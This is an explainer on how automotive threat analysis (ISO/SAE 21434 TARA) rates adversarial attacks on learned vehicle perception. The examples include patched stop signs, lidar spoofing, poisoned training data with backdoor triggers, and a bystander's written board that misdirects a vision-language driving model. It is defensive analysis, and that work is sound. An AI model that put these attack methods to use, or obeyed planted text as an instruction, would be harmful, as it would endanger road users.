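# Rating the severity of adversarial attacks on learned perception in automated vehicles

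## How security risk in vehicles is rated, and what is different about learned perception

Automated vehicles sense the road with cameras, radar and lidar, and use neural networks to interpret much of the data. Engineers train these networks on examples, where they would once have written rules. Researchers have found many ways to make the networks misinterpret a scene, including altered road signs, false laser returns and tampered training images. A vehicle maker that learns of such an attack has to decide how serious it is, usually by rating it.

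Car makers rate a security threat by the harm it could do and how easily an attacker could carry it out. The software industry gives individual flaws public ID numbers and scores them from 0 to 10, which helps vendors decide which to patch first. Engineers designed both systems for conventional code, and it is much less clear what the ratings mean for a model that learned its behaviour from data.

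### From sensor to control

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) describes the standard pipeline of an automated vehicle as sensing, perception, planning and control. Sensors record the surroundings, and perception turns the recordings into a description of the scene. In the paper's example, perception takes camera images and produces a list of detected objects or a map that labels each part of the image as road, pedestrian and so on. The planner uses this description to choose a path and a speed, which the control stage converts into steering, throttle and brake commands.

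Learned perception is the part of this system in which trained neural networks turn sensor data into objects, lanes and signs. The planner usually has no other information about the street, so if perception misses a cyclist, the planner will treat the lane as empty unless a second sensor or a stored map contradicts the first sensor. Some developers also train networks to do the planning, or train a single network to compute a path directly from camera images, which may leave no intermediate list of objects to check.

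An adversarial input is an object, pattern or signal designed to make a model give the wrong output without altering the model itself. A sign classifier computes a score for each possible sign and outputs the one with the highest score. Many small changes to an image, each chosen to shift the scores in the same direction, can together make a different sign score highest, even when a person sees an ordinary sign with a sticker on it.

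Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters training data so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker wants. Poisoning may make the model worse overall, or it may plant a backdoor, a fault that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears, such as a small mark in the picture. Someone who can edit the finished model file could also plant a backdoor without touching any training data.

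Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With full ("white-box") access, an attacker has the network's structure and trained weights, and can calculate which change to an input affects the output most. With query-only ("black-box") access, the attacker can submit inputs and observe outputs, and has to search by trial and error. A bystander on a public road has even less access, because they see only how the vehicle behaves. Such an attacker may design the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the vehicle's. The degree to which an attack designed on one model works on another is called transferability. Where it is high, keeping the vehicle's own model secret gives little protection.

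Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack produces the intended error. A trial can be a single image, one pass of a vehicle, or a vehicle outcome such as a missed stop. A high rate per image need not mean a high rate per outcome, so the rate is hard to interpret unless the report states what counts as a trial.

### Three running examples

The first example is a stop sign with a printed patch on it. The camera records the sign and patch accurately, but the network classifies the sign as a different one or fails to detect it. The attacker needs access to the sign but not to the car.

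Laser spoofing interferes with the lidar measurement itself. A lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates distance from how long their reflections take to return. An attacker with a line of sight to the sensor sends their own pulses, which make the lidar record points where there is no surface. The perception network could process these points exactly as it would real ones, and if it groups them into a vehicle, the planner may brake hard on an open road.

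In the last example, a supplier trains a sign classifier on a dataset that includes images of signs with a small mark and a wrong label. The model passes its tests because the test images lack the mark, but every vehicle that runs it can misread a real sign once someone adds the mark to that sign.

### The rating procedure, step by step

Car makers rate threats with the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, a standard developed jointly by ISO, the international standards body, and SAE International, an engineering association. The first edition, published in August 2021, is still current. Krzeszewski (2025), a co-convener of the joint working group, wrote in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that he expected development of a second edition to start in 2026 and take three years or more, with no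 change in scope or structure. His list of major planned changes includes nothing on machine learning, and analysts will probably use the present procedure until at least 2029.

ISO describes the standard as not legally mandatory, but *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), does require a risk assessment. An approval authority must refuse type approval, the permit that a new vehicle model needs, if the maker did not perform an exhaustive one. The regulation's requirements closely match the standard's, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. This makes a TARA the obvious way to meet them.

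Analysts begin by defining the item, meaning the component or group of components that performs a vehicle function. They draw its boundary, note its interfaces and record their assumptions about its surroundings. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) works through an example from the standard's annex, a headlamp system that switches to low beam when a camera detects an approaching car.

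The analysts then identify assets, which are things of value whose compromise could lead to damage. They pair each asset with a property that an attacker could violate, typically confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the headlamp system, one such pair is the integrity of the data communication that carries the request to switch the lamps on or off. Each pair leads to a damage scenario, which describes the resulting harm on the road. In this case, the lamps go out while the car is travelling at night at medium speed, and the car hits a tree.

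A threat scenario states which asset an attacker compromises, how the attacker does it, which security property of the asset is lost, and what damage results. For example, a spoofed signal destroys the integrity of the lamp request, and the lamps switch off. Analysts often find threat scenarios with a checklist such as Microsoft's STRIDE, which covers six kinds of threat, from spoofing to elevation of privilege. One threat scenario can lead to several damage scenarios, each with its own risk value.

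The impact rating measures the harm of a damage scenario to road users in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) and on four levels: negligible, moderate, major and severe. The safety criteria come from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, which covers accidental failures. The collision with the tree rates as severe. A second damage scenario in the annex, in which the automatic high beam sticks on low because someone has blocked the information about approaching cars, rates as moderate in the operational category. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, insist that analysts rate impact from the consequence and never from how severe the technique seems, so a sophisticated laboratory attack on something unimportant is still a low-impact threat.

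Attack path analysis identifies the actions an attacker would have to take to carry out a threat. Analysts can work down from a threat scenario to those actions, or up from known vulnerabilities to the threats they make possible. For the lamp request, the path starts at the navigation unit's Bluetooth interface. The compromised unit sends malicious control signals, and a gateway passes them to the actuator that switches the lamps.

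Each path then gets an attack feasibility rating of very low, low, medium or high. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) explains the scale in terms of effort, with "high" meaning that a path takes little effort and "very low" that it takes a great deal. The standard offers three example methods: adding up points for the attack potential a path requires, computing an exploitability score, or looking only at how remotely the attacker can act. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard gives the example of using the highest rating among them. The headlamp path rates as medium.

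Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1, the lowest, to 5. The standard includes this example matrix, which Marques and colleagues reproduce:

| Impact rating | Very low feasibility | Low feasibility | Medium feasibility | High feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tree collision, severe with medium feasibility, comes out at 4. The stuck low beam, moderate with low feasibility, gets a 2.

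The last step is to decide how to treat the risk. According to *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023), a maker can avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with countermeasures, share it through contracts or insurance, or accept it. If the maker shares a risk, or accepts one based on an assumption, the standard requires the maker to record the reasoning as a cybersecurity claim, which it may then have to monitor.

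### How much the risk value depends on the method

The matrix is an example, not a requirement. Unger and colleagues, who reproduce the same sixteen cells, place it in the informative parts of the standard. Abouelnaga and Jakobs note that a manufacturer may use a different matrix or its own formula, and they summarize the standard as presenting what to do but not how to do it.

This freedom affects the ratings of even ordinary attacks. Marques and colleagues rated the headlamp attack again with their own method, which takes likelihood, required skill and severity from CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns. They got a 3, where the annex gives a 4. They attribute the difference to how their method calculates feasibility, but their own matrix suggests that it comes from severity. Like the annex, the matrix gives a 4 for the middle feasibility level and the top severity level. The value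 fell to 3 because CAPEC rates the severity of the Bluetooth attack pattern as "high", one step below the top. That rating describes the technique in general and doesn't account for a specific outcome such as hitting a tree.

In the severe row, each step in feasibility changes the risk value by one, so an error of one level in feasibility puts the risk value off by one. All three running examples could plausibly end in a death. If analysts therefore rate all three as severe, their ranking depends only on feasibility.

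### Identifiers and scores for software flaws

The software industry's system deals with flaws in products that already exist. A CVE identifier (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public number given to one vulnerability in a product, so that the finder, the vendor and the people who run the product know they mean the same flaw. A CWE entry (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogued type of weakness that many vulnerabilities can share. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, scores the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, and organisations use the scores to decide what to patch first. In vehicle security, one of the standard's three example methods for rating feasibility also uses the exploitability part of a CVSS score.

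### Five assumptions behind the ratings

An analyst can apply the same steps to learned perception, as Pavlitska and colleagues did. They treated sensor data, the network's behaviour and its outputs as assets. They rated the feasibility of placing an adversarial sticker on a vehicle as medium, because the attacker must be physically close, and that of uploading manipulated training images as high, because they considered injection easy. If the impact were severe, the example matrix would give these attacks risk values of 4 and 5, respectively. However, they justified each rating in only a few words and gave no figures for how often the sticker works or how hard it is to get an image into a real manufacturer's training set.

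So the procedure will produce a number, but it will mean the same thing as it does for conventional code only if five conditions hold, at least approximately.

1. A flaw has a location. UNECE defines a vulnerability as a weakness "of an asset or mitigation", and in the headlamp example an engineer knows where to look, namely at the navigation unit's Bluetooth interface. Nobody can point in the same way to the part of a classifier that makes it misread a patched stop sign. Pavlitska and colleagues distinguish limitations that come from "nurture", such as biased data, from those that come from the "nature" of neural networks, and they suggest that susceptibility to adversarial inputs may belong to the latter. Poisoned training data is a partial exception. The images exist as files that someone could in principle find, even if the fault they leave behind has no such address.

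2. An exploit repeats. The matrix has no place for an attack that works a third of the time. With conventional code this seldom matters, since the same message to the same software normally has the same effect. A trained network is often just as predictable when the pixels are identical, but a moving camera hardly ever records identical pixels, because distance, angle and light keep changing. Hardware security has already met a milder form of the problem. Breier and Hou count the repeatability of an induced hardware fault as part of the time an attack takes, which makes sense for an attacker who has the component on a bench and can keep trying. Someone who has stuck a patch on a sign gets one attempt per passing car, though possibly a great many cars.

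3. Analysts can estimate effort per attack path. In the headlamp example the attacker carries out a sequence of steps, and an expert can say roughly what each one takes. With a printed patch, most of the work may go into designing the pattern. Once that exists, a second attacker needs only the file and a printer. The design work in turn depends on whether the attacker has full or query-only access, and on transferability, which nobody can read off the vehicle's architecture. The attacker who poisons training images does the main work before the vehicle is on the road at all.

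4. Analysts can read the harm from the function. Headlamps that go out at night are dangerous whatever made them go out. A misread sign has no such fixed consequence. The planner may check the sign against a map, or the car may already be slowing behind another one. A false lidar obstacle could cause a gentle slowdown in a side street or an emergency stop in front of a lorry. Pavlitska and colleagues justify the high impact of their sticker with the words "potential crash", and how much potential there is depends on the rest of the vehicle and on the traffic around it.

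5. A fix removes the flaw. If the maker repairs the navigation unit's Bluetooth software, that attack path closes and analysts can rate the threat again without it. For attacks on the network's robustness, Pavlitska and colleagues propose robust training, detection and monitoring of the dataset's integrity, and they classify all of these as risk reduction. Retraining may blunt one patch and leave the model open to the next. Deleting the poisoned images does nothing for cars already on the road until the supplier has trained a new model and the maker has installed it. A road crew can end the attack on the stop sign by peeling off the patch, and the model will be exactly as easy to fool as before.

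## Describing an attack on a model as a threat scenario

In the headlamp example, an analyst could easily name the compromised asset and the security property it lost, because a forged message replaced a real one. With the patched stop sign, the attacker never touches the vehicle. The camera works, the software is the version the maker shipped, and every message on the vehicle's internal network is genuine. The car may still drive straight through a junction, so the analyst has to list an asset for this attack too.

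### What a patch on a sign compromises

The sign itself is one candidate, since someone has tampered with it. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on vehicle cameras, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) divide the image pipeline into four successive layers: the physical world, the sensor, the stage that prepares the image, and the applications, which include the neural networks. But a TARA covers the maker's item, and the sign belongs to a road authority. The analyst could record an assumption that signs are intact, but that would exclude the attack from the analysis. Kühr and colleagues also found no work devoted purely to defences in the physical world, so research offers little help with protecting the sign.

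The next candidate is sensor data, which Pavlitska and colleagues use. In their analysis, an attacker who places a crafted object in the scene adds "malicious noise to the sensor data". This stretches the word integrity a good deal, because the camera has accurately recorded what was in front of it. With the patched sign, any check that the data reached the network unaltered would pass. Other attacks do corrupt the data, and Kühr and colleagues describe two: controlled light that adds stripes to the image from a sensor that reads out line by line, and manipulated images that an attacker injects into the link between camera and processor. A strong beam that saturates the sensor causes a loss of availability. Laser spoofing is clearly an attack on sensor data too.

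The analyst could instead name the model's behaviour as the asset, but it is hard to say how a patch violates the integrity of that behaviour. If integrity means freedom from unauthorised change, the patch doesn't violate it, because the trained weights and the network's calculation stay the same. Integrity could also mean correct behaviour on every possible input, but the model lacked that before the attack. This asset suits data poisoning much better, because there the attacker changes what the model learns.

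That leaves the perception output, which is wrong whenever the patch fools the network.

| Candidate asset | Patch on a stop sign | False laser returns | Poisoned sign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data on the road | Accurate | False | Accurate |
| Trained model | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed during training |
| Perception output | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong when the trigger appears |

The output is probably the best entry for the patch. The threat scenario would then be that an attacker sticks a printed pattern on a stop sign, the output of sign recognition loses its integrity, and the vehicle enters the junction without stopping. However, the output is wrong in all three columns, so naming it does little to help an engineer decide where to intervene.

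Even the security property that an attack violates can be debatable. For *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Dede, Hamon and colleagues trained a sign detector on a public set of German road scenes and attacked it in two ways. A sticker-like change made the detector read a "keep right" sign as "priority road", which is a loss of integrity. The other attack added faint noise across the whole image, and the detector reported more than 100 signs with high confidence. Those reports are false, so integrity fits, but an analyst could equally argue that the real signs have become unavailable among the false ones.

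The choice of asset shouldn't change the risk value, which depends on the damage and the attack path, but it does affect what the maker does next. A maker that lists "sensor data" as the asset may decide to authenticate the link between camera and processor, which would stop injected images but not the patch. Listing "perception output" may lead to comparing the reported sign with a stored map, and listing "model behaviour" may lead to retraining.

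### Nine ratings for a camera system

Pavlitska and colleagues apply the whole procedure to a camera-based perception module, alongside a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the ISO 26262 procedure for accidental failures. In a HARA, analysts rate how severe the injury would be, how often the vehicle is exposed to the relevant situation, and whether someone could still regain control. They combine the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level. The HARA and the TARA share a definition of the item. The analysts then ask how each known limitation of neural networks could degrade the item's functions, list the resulting hazards and threats, and rate the two separately. The process produces safety goals from the HARA and risk treatment decisions from the TARA.

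The paper takes five limitations of neural networks from an existing taxonomy. They generalize poorly to scenes unlike their training data. They need a lot of computing power, which can delay the output, and their decisions are hard to explain. They can produce implausible detections with high confidence, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. They also lack robustness, which adversarial inputs exploit.

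Pavlitska and colleagues started with six assets. They set aside the runtime environment, the configuration and calibration data, and the pipeline for training and updating the model, on the grounds that network limitations don't directly affect them. For the other three, they arrived at these ratings:

| Limitation | Asset | Threat | Feasibility and reason given | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Network behaviour | Unseen object causes failure | Medium: rare input | High |
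| Generalization | Perception outputs | Shift in the data leads to missed detection | Medium: rare input | High |
| Efficiency | Network behaviour | Fast-changing scene slows perception | Medium: hard to exploit | Medium |
| Efficiency | Perception outputs | Late output affects planning | Low: internal issue | Low |
| Explainability | Network behaviour | Misclassification that nobody can trace | Medium: traceability gap | Medium |
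| Plausibility | Network behaviour | Inconsistent object leads to a wrong decision | Low: detectable if monitored | Medium |
| Robustness | Sensor data | Crafted object in the scene | Medium: physical access | High |
| Robustness | Network behaviour | Manipulated images in the training data | High: easy injection | High |
| Robustness | Perception outputs | Sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | Medium: physical proximity | High |

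The crafted object and the sticker are nearly the same attack. In both, someone puts a pattern where the camera will see it, and the ratings match. They are listed separately because the analysts assigned them to different assets. A manufacturer that counted entries to see where its problems lie would count this attack twice.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker uploads images to a training dataset, so the obvious asset is the training pipeline. Pavlitska and colleagues had excluded the pipeline, so they put the attack under network behaviour, yet the treatment they chose, dataset monitoring, is a control on the pipeline. Excluding the pipeline makes sense in a study of the inherent weaknesses of neural networks, but a manufacturer's own TARA should include it.

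All three robustness threats are rated high risk. Poisoning has a higher feasibility rating than the other two, but a scale with only three risk levels does not reflect this difference.

Some of the reasons in the feasibility column don't describe an attacker's effort. An unseen object gets a medium rating because it is a "rare input". Rarity matters for accidents, where the vehicle has to encounter the object by chance, but an attacker can supply one. "Internal issue" is a reason why a fault might stay inside the system, not a measure of how hard it would be for someone to cause it. These reasons seem to have been carried over from the safety half of the workflow to the security half.

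Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their risk levels, which is that assigning them was inherently subjective. They relied on their own judgement, not on incident data or agreement among several experts. They also considered only cameras, which excludes laser spoofing. Their table is therefore weak evidence about which of the nine threats a maker should worry about most.

### Methods adapted to automated driving

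Other researchers have tried to adapt the procedure itself. In his doctoral dissertation, *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Ghosh (2024) analysed the perception system of an automated vehicle twice, first with ISO/SAE 21434 and then with STPA-Sec, the security version of systems-theoretic process analysis. STPA-Sec begins with losses that must not happen and works back to hazards and their causes. That order suits the patched sign rather well, because the analyst can begin with "the car runs a stop sign" without first deciding which component the attacker has damaged.

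After comparing the results, Ghosh combined the two approaches, as he and three co-authors had done in a 2023 article. He made the impact rating depend on which object the system gets wrong, using parameters drawn from real crash data, and added an "AI robustness factor" to the feasibility rating. He calculated this factor for different perception algorithms and compared it in normal, abnormal and adversarial conditions. Two vehicles with identical wiring and interfaces could get different feasibility ratings because one has a more robust network. The ordinary procedure would have no obvious place to record that difference.

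The factor's reliability depends on the tests behind it, though. A network may resist the attacks its developers tried and fail against a new one, so the rating would need to state which attacks the robustness figure covers. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) also object in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that the approach complicates the risk calculation.

Benyahya and colleagues' method, TARA 2.0, is for vehicles at levels 4 and 5 on SAE's scale of driving automation. A level 4 vehicle drives itself and deals with its own failures under set conditions, and a level 5 vehicle does so anywhere. The method adds three privacy goals to the usual security properties: unlinkability, accountability and compliance. It also adds the automation level to the feasibility rating, because a driver or remote operator may be able to step in. In their example, an attacker feeds false satellite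 positions into the vehicle's internal network, and the feasibility rating could rise from medium at level 4 to high at level 5.

It is debatable whether the operator's alertness belongs under feasibility, since it doesn't make the false signal any harder to send. An alert operator can limit the consequences, which a HARA would count as controllability. The distinction would matter for a patched sign, because putting up the patch takes the same effort regardless of who, if anyone, is in the car.

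TARA 2.0 also includes an index of the experts' objectivity. The experts give themselves marks between 0 and 1 for certainty, peer review, use of measurable tools and impartiality, and the index is the average. In the worked example, impartiality gets only 0.5 because the experts came from vehicle makers. An index like this would be useful for attacks on learned perception, where much of the rating is guesswork. Pavlitska and colleagues' own account suggests that their ratings would probably get low marks for peer review and measurement.

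Benyahya and colleagues tested the method on the processing unit of an automated driving system, whose functions include object detection and path planning. They identified 14 assets and used Microsoft's threat modelling tool to generate 550 threats, which they filtered and grouped into 40 scenarios. However, the two cases they work through in detail, false satellite positions and the linking of location data to a person, are not attacks on what a network has learned. They acknowledge that the tool's automotive template doesn't fully incorporate autonomous driving, so even a long list of generated threats may still not cover the model.

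*TARA+AD*, a master's thesis (Loskin, 2023), deals less directly with attacks on the model. Loskin found no existing method that met all the requirements and recommendations of the cybersecurity standard, so she combined the best features of two. She tested the combined method on vehicle communication, which she considered the easiest interface to attack. A method with "automated driving" in its name therefore doesn't necessarily cover neural networks.

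Dede and colleagues do include the model in their five hypothetical scenarios. For altered signs and lane markings, they list the recognition algorithms, the sensors and the vehicle's functions as affected assets but don't say which security property each one loses. They rate impact as medium to high, depending on the marking and what the vehicle uses it for. They don't rate feasibility, so no risk value can be calculated from the scenarios.

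Dede and colleagues do record how far an attack spreads, which the standard's example matrix leaves out. They rate the "cascade effect" of an altered sign as low because it affects only cars that pass it, and that of a hacked update server as high because it can send a malicious model to a whole fleet. Two attacks with severe impact and medium feasibility would both have a risk value of 4, even if one endangered traffic at a single junction and the other endangered every car of the same type. Dede and colleagues also estimate recovery time, which for an altered sign is a matter of hours once someone has noticed it.

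### Accident or attack

Snow on a stop sign and a patch on a stop sign can cause the same misreading. The error is a security matter if someone intended it and a safety matter otherwise. Benyahya, Lenard and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment Methodologies*, trace this division to the definition of an asset, which is something to protect from accidental harm for safety engineers and from malicious harm for security engineers.

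Several standards cover accidental hazards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise without a fault, including those from the limits of sensors and machine learning, such as a network misreading a snowy sign. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks. They consider ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, the most comprehensive guidance on risks from machine learning. It recommends redundant systems, robustness tests and more varied training data.

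The American standard ANSI/UL 4600, on the safety of autonomous products, explicitly identifies vulnerability to adversarial inputs as a challenge and requires makers to justify their safety claims rigorously. A patch on a sign can therefore come up in a maker's safety argument as well as in its TARA. In the comparison by Pavlitska and colleagues, ISO/SAE 21434 covers only one of the five neural network limitations, and ISO 26262 covers none.

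Safety and security are worth analysing together because the same weakness often affects both. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit the same sensitivity to small changes that causes accidental errors. Dede and colleagues make a similar point about AI in general, and expect work on these problems to benefit both safety and security. Cui and Zhang propose an integrated method for autonomous vehicles partly because they found little literature that analysed the two together. Another reason is that the cause of a crash may be unclear. The vehicle's log may show that it misread a sign, but not whether the mark on the sign was idle graffiti or a deliberate attack. If separate teams handle the two possibilities, each may leave the case to the other.

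The case against rating an attack with a HARA is mostly about likelihood. A HARA can use exposure, meaning how often a situation comes up in normal driving, because conditions such as snow aren't timed to cause harm. An attacker can pick the junction, weather and time of day at which an error does most harm, so exposure is very weak evidence of how likely an attack is. Analysts can easily confuse the two, as the "rare input" ratings show.

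Benyahya and colleagues kept TARA 2.0 separate from safety assessment so that it would stay focused on cybersecurity and privacy. They also criticize several earlier joint methods for lacking concrete demonstrations. Pavlitska and colleagues argue for a joint workflow, but their results also give some support to separation, because a merged score would have hidden a difference between safety and security. They found that a lack of plausibility has a relatively low safety impact but presents a higher security risk, since an attacker may create an implausible input that doesn't trigger the usual safety response.

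The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the joint workflow still rates hazards and threats in separate tables. Both teams can reasonably share the same description of the item, list of the network's weaknesses and test results. For example, a test of how a classifier handles partly covered signs is useful whether or not an attacker covered them. The teams should estimate likelihood separately, because the likelihood of a hazard depends on how often it occurs, while the likelihood of a threat depends on what an attacker can do.

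### When the target is a learned planner

For the patched sign, the perception output was the best candidate because it was the first thing to go wrong. Attacks on learned planning can leave even the perception output correct.

Attacks on planning have received much less attention in work on cameras. Of the 42 security papers that Kühr and colleagues classified, 29 concern the physical world or the sensor, and their table lists only one under planning. In one of Dede and colleagues' five scenarios, an attacker targets the planner by getting into the car's head unit (the infotainment computer) over the internet, moving from there to the internal network, and making small changes to the scene description that perception sends to the planner. The planner is a model trained by reinforcement learning, meaning it learned by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. The changes lead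 it to pick the wrong manoeuvre, such as accelerating at a stop sign.

Most of this attack fits the standard procedure. The asset is the data passing between two components, the attack compromises its integrity, and the attack path starts at a known interface that the maker can repair. Only the planner's sensitivity to small changes is specific to machine learning. Blocking access through the head unit leaves that sensitivity in place, and other attackers may be able to exploit it from outside the car.

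One way to attack a model in an automated vehicle is to drive near the vehicle. An automated vehicle has to estimate where other road users will be in a few seconds, and many systems use a trained network to predict their paths from their recent movements. An attacker could drive in a way that makes the network predict a lane change that never comes. The automated vehicle might then brake hard with a lorry behind it.

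In this case the sensor data is accurate, and so is the perception output, because the other car was in every position that the system reported. All three assets in the analysis by Pavlitska and colleagues appear intact because that analysis stops at perception. The analyst has to add the predicted path as a separate asset and write that the prediction has lost its integrity.

Integrity is harder to define for a prediction, however. A network that classifies a stop sign as anything else is wrong immediately, but a reasonable prediction may still not come true. If the network predicts a lane change that does not happen, and an attentive human driver would also have expected it, the network made no special error. To avoid counting every surprising manoeuvre as an attack, the analyst would need to compare the prediction with a reference, such as the judgement of human drivers or a second prediction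 method, and set a limit on how far the network may depart from it.

Intent doesn't settle whether a movement belongs in the safety analysis or the TARA either. Someone who edges towards an automated car because they know it will give way wants to influence its planner, but doesn't want to cause a crash. Dede and colleagues define intentional threats as malevolent exploitation that aims to cause offence and harm, and this driver doesn't really meet that definition. A safety analysis could cover the bluff as ordinary traffic behaviour, since drivers bluff each other at merges every day. The TARA would cover the same movement by someone who had worked out in advance which path would trigger hard braking.

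If a single network turns camera images directly into steering, the analyst has no predicted path to list. Dede and colleagues cite research in which an adversarial input changed a steering network's predicted direction. The analyst can name the steering command as the asset that lost its integrity, but can't say whether the network was wrong about the road, another vehicle or the right response to them. This may not matter much for the rating, but it matters for treatment because the maker has no intermediate output to check.

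### When a model obeys what it reads

Text creates a different difficulty for vision-language models, which are networks trained on both images and text that can describe a scene in words and respond to written instructions. Developers can also use such a model to choose a car's manoeuvres. A bystander could then hold up a board with an instruction on it, and the car might follow it into a closed road.

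The camera recorded the board accurately and the model read the words correctly, but it wrongly treated text in the street as an instruction. Under Microsoft's STRIDE checklist, this could be spoofing, because the bystander poses as somebody entitled to direct traffic. It could also be elevation of privilege, because the model gives a stranger's words the authority of a passenger or operator.

A maker can't solve the problem by having the model ignore all text, because cars must obey many written signs, including temporary ones at roadworks. Whether a car should obey a hand-held board may also depend on whether a road worker is holding it. The attacker has undermined the authenticity of an instruction, which confidentiality, integrity and availability cover only awkwardly. Analysts can use other properties where they need them. Pavlitska and colleagues used non-repudiation for decisions that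 nobody can trace, and TARA 2.0 adds privacy goals in the same way. In a usable threat scenario, a person without authority displays a written instruction, the driving instruction loses its authenticity, and the vehicle enters a closed road.

A maker would therefore have to test more than accuracy on road signs, the usual measure for a sign classifier, because it wouldn't reveal this weakness. A model that reads small or untidy writing better might be easier to misdirect. Dede and colleagues list the authentication of markings and traffic signs as a gap, and suggest that vehicles could also receive sign information by radio. That could help with permanent signs, but it would help less with a hand-held board at an accident, which the car may only be able to judge by who is holding it.

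An analyst can write down both scenarios using these definitions. To rate them, the analyst would also need trials on the specific driving system that show how often a planned manoeuvre or a written instruction changes what the vehicle does.

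## Rating impact when an attack works only some of the time

A stop sign with an adversarial patch does harm only when a car fails to stop for it, which might happen on some passes but not others. An impact rating describes how bad the outcome would be if it occurred, but not how often a misread sign leads to it.

### The impact scale

Black Duck, a software security company, points out that all four impact ratings (safety, financial, operational and privacy) measure harm to road users, not to the company. The financial rating therefore includes the repair bill of an owner whose car ran a stop sign, but not the company's cost of recalling cars with a poisoned sign classifier.

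The company itemis, which sells software for these analyses, notes that one damage scenario can fall into several categories. A false lidar obstacle that halts a car in a side street might be moderate for operations and negligible for safety, while the same obstacle on a motorway could be severe for safety. The company also warns that two teams' impact levels are not comparable if the teams choose different stakeholders or categories, even though each analysis looks consistent on its own.

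The safety levels use the ISO 26262 definitions. LDRA, a maker of software testing tools, describes them as the same metric used to determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level. The injury descriptions below come from *Risk Graph*, an Ansys help page on HEAVENS, another threat analysis method that adopted the ISO 26262 classes.

| ISO 26262 class | Injuries | Impact rating for safety |
|---|---|---|
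| S0 | None | Negligible |
| S1 | Light and moderate | Moderate |
| S2 | Severe and life-threatening, survival probable | Major |
| S3 | Life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal | Severe |

To choose a class, the analyst has to imagine a particular crash. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that assist with hazard analysis, includes a rule of thumb that is not part of the standard. Any scenario with a pedestrian or cyclist gets S3. For other road users, the class depends on the difference in speed: S3 from 30 km/h, S2 from 15 km/h, S1 for any smaller difference, and S0 for none. By this rule, the same misread stop sign leads to an S3 case if the car runs the sign at 50 km/h and hits a stationary car, and to an S1 case if it brakes late and hits the stationary car at 10 km/h.

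The TARA takes only the severity class from a HARA, not the ratings for exposure and controllability. A severe impact rating therefore means that a fatal crash is possible, but it does not indicate how many misread signs would lead to one.

### How an error gets from one image to a crash

Between a wrong output for one image and a crash there are several stages at which the error can disappear.

A car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph covers the last 50 metres in under four seconds, and a camera that takes 20 images a second records about 75 images in that time. If the detector misses the sign in one of them, the tracker, which links detections from one image to the next, will normally fill the gap. The tracker starts a track after a set number of consecutive detections and deletes it only after a set number of consecutive misses. Autoware, an open-source driving system, has used settings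 of 3 and 5, and one research tracker used 4 and 40. With the research tracker's settings, the detector has to miss the sign for two seconds before the tracker drops it.

The chance that an attack deletes a track therefore depends heavily on how often it succeeds per image. If a patch hides the sign in 60% of images, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it hides the sign in 40 given consecutive images is about one in 750 million. At 98% per image, the chance is about 45%. Real misses tend to come in streaks, because glare or an awkward angle lasts for more than one image, and this makes long runs of misses more likely. Still, an attack that succeeds in most images can easily fail to delete a single track.

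Sensor fusion, the step that combines data from several sensors, can also keep an error from spreading. Lidar may well detect a pedestrian the camera has missed, though it can't easily confirm what is printed on a sign. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces attacks through such stages and notes the conditions for each step. When laser spoofing hides an object, the error gets past fusion only if lidar dominates the combined result. It leads to a collision if the missed detections are nearly continuous and affect a moving object at close range. If spoofing only delays lidar detection, whether it causes a planning error depends on the scenario. An attack that corrupts the vehicle's estimate of its own motion involves fewer steps, since the wrong estimate causes a planning error and the car leaves the road.

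The planner's response depends on braking distance, which is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. A car at 30 mph that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 15 metres. If the tracker is already tracking the stop sign when the car is 15 metres away, the car can stop, and later misses will probably not matter. If the detector first recognises the sign at 10 metres, the car cannot stop in time. An attack therefore has to work in the stretch just before the braking point. If it does, the car misses the stop, but it crashes only if someone else is in the junction and neither they nor anyone in the car reacts in time.

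### Simulated drives past a patched stop sign

Researchers knew early on that a model is only one component of a driving system. In *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed the field and built a shared platform for testing attacks on the whole system. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) then measured how the effect of stop-sign attacks on the model alone differs from their effect on the whole system.

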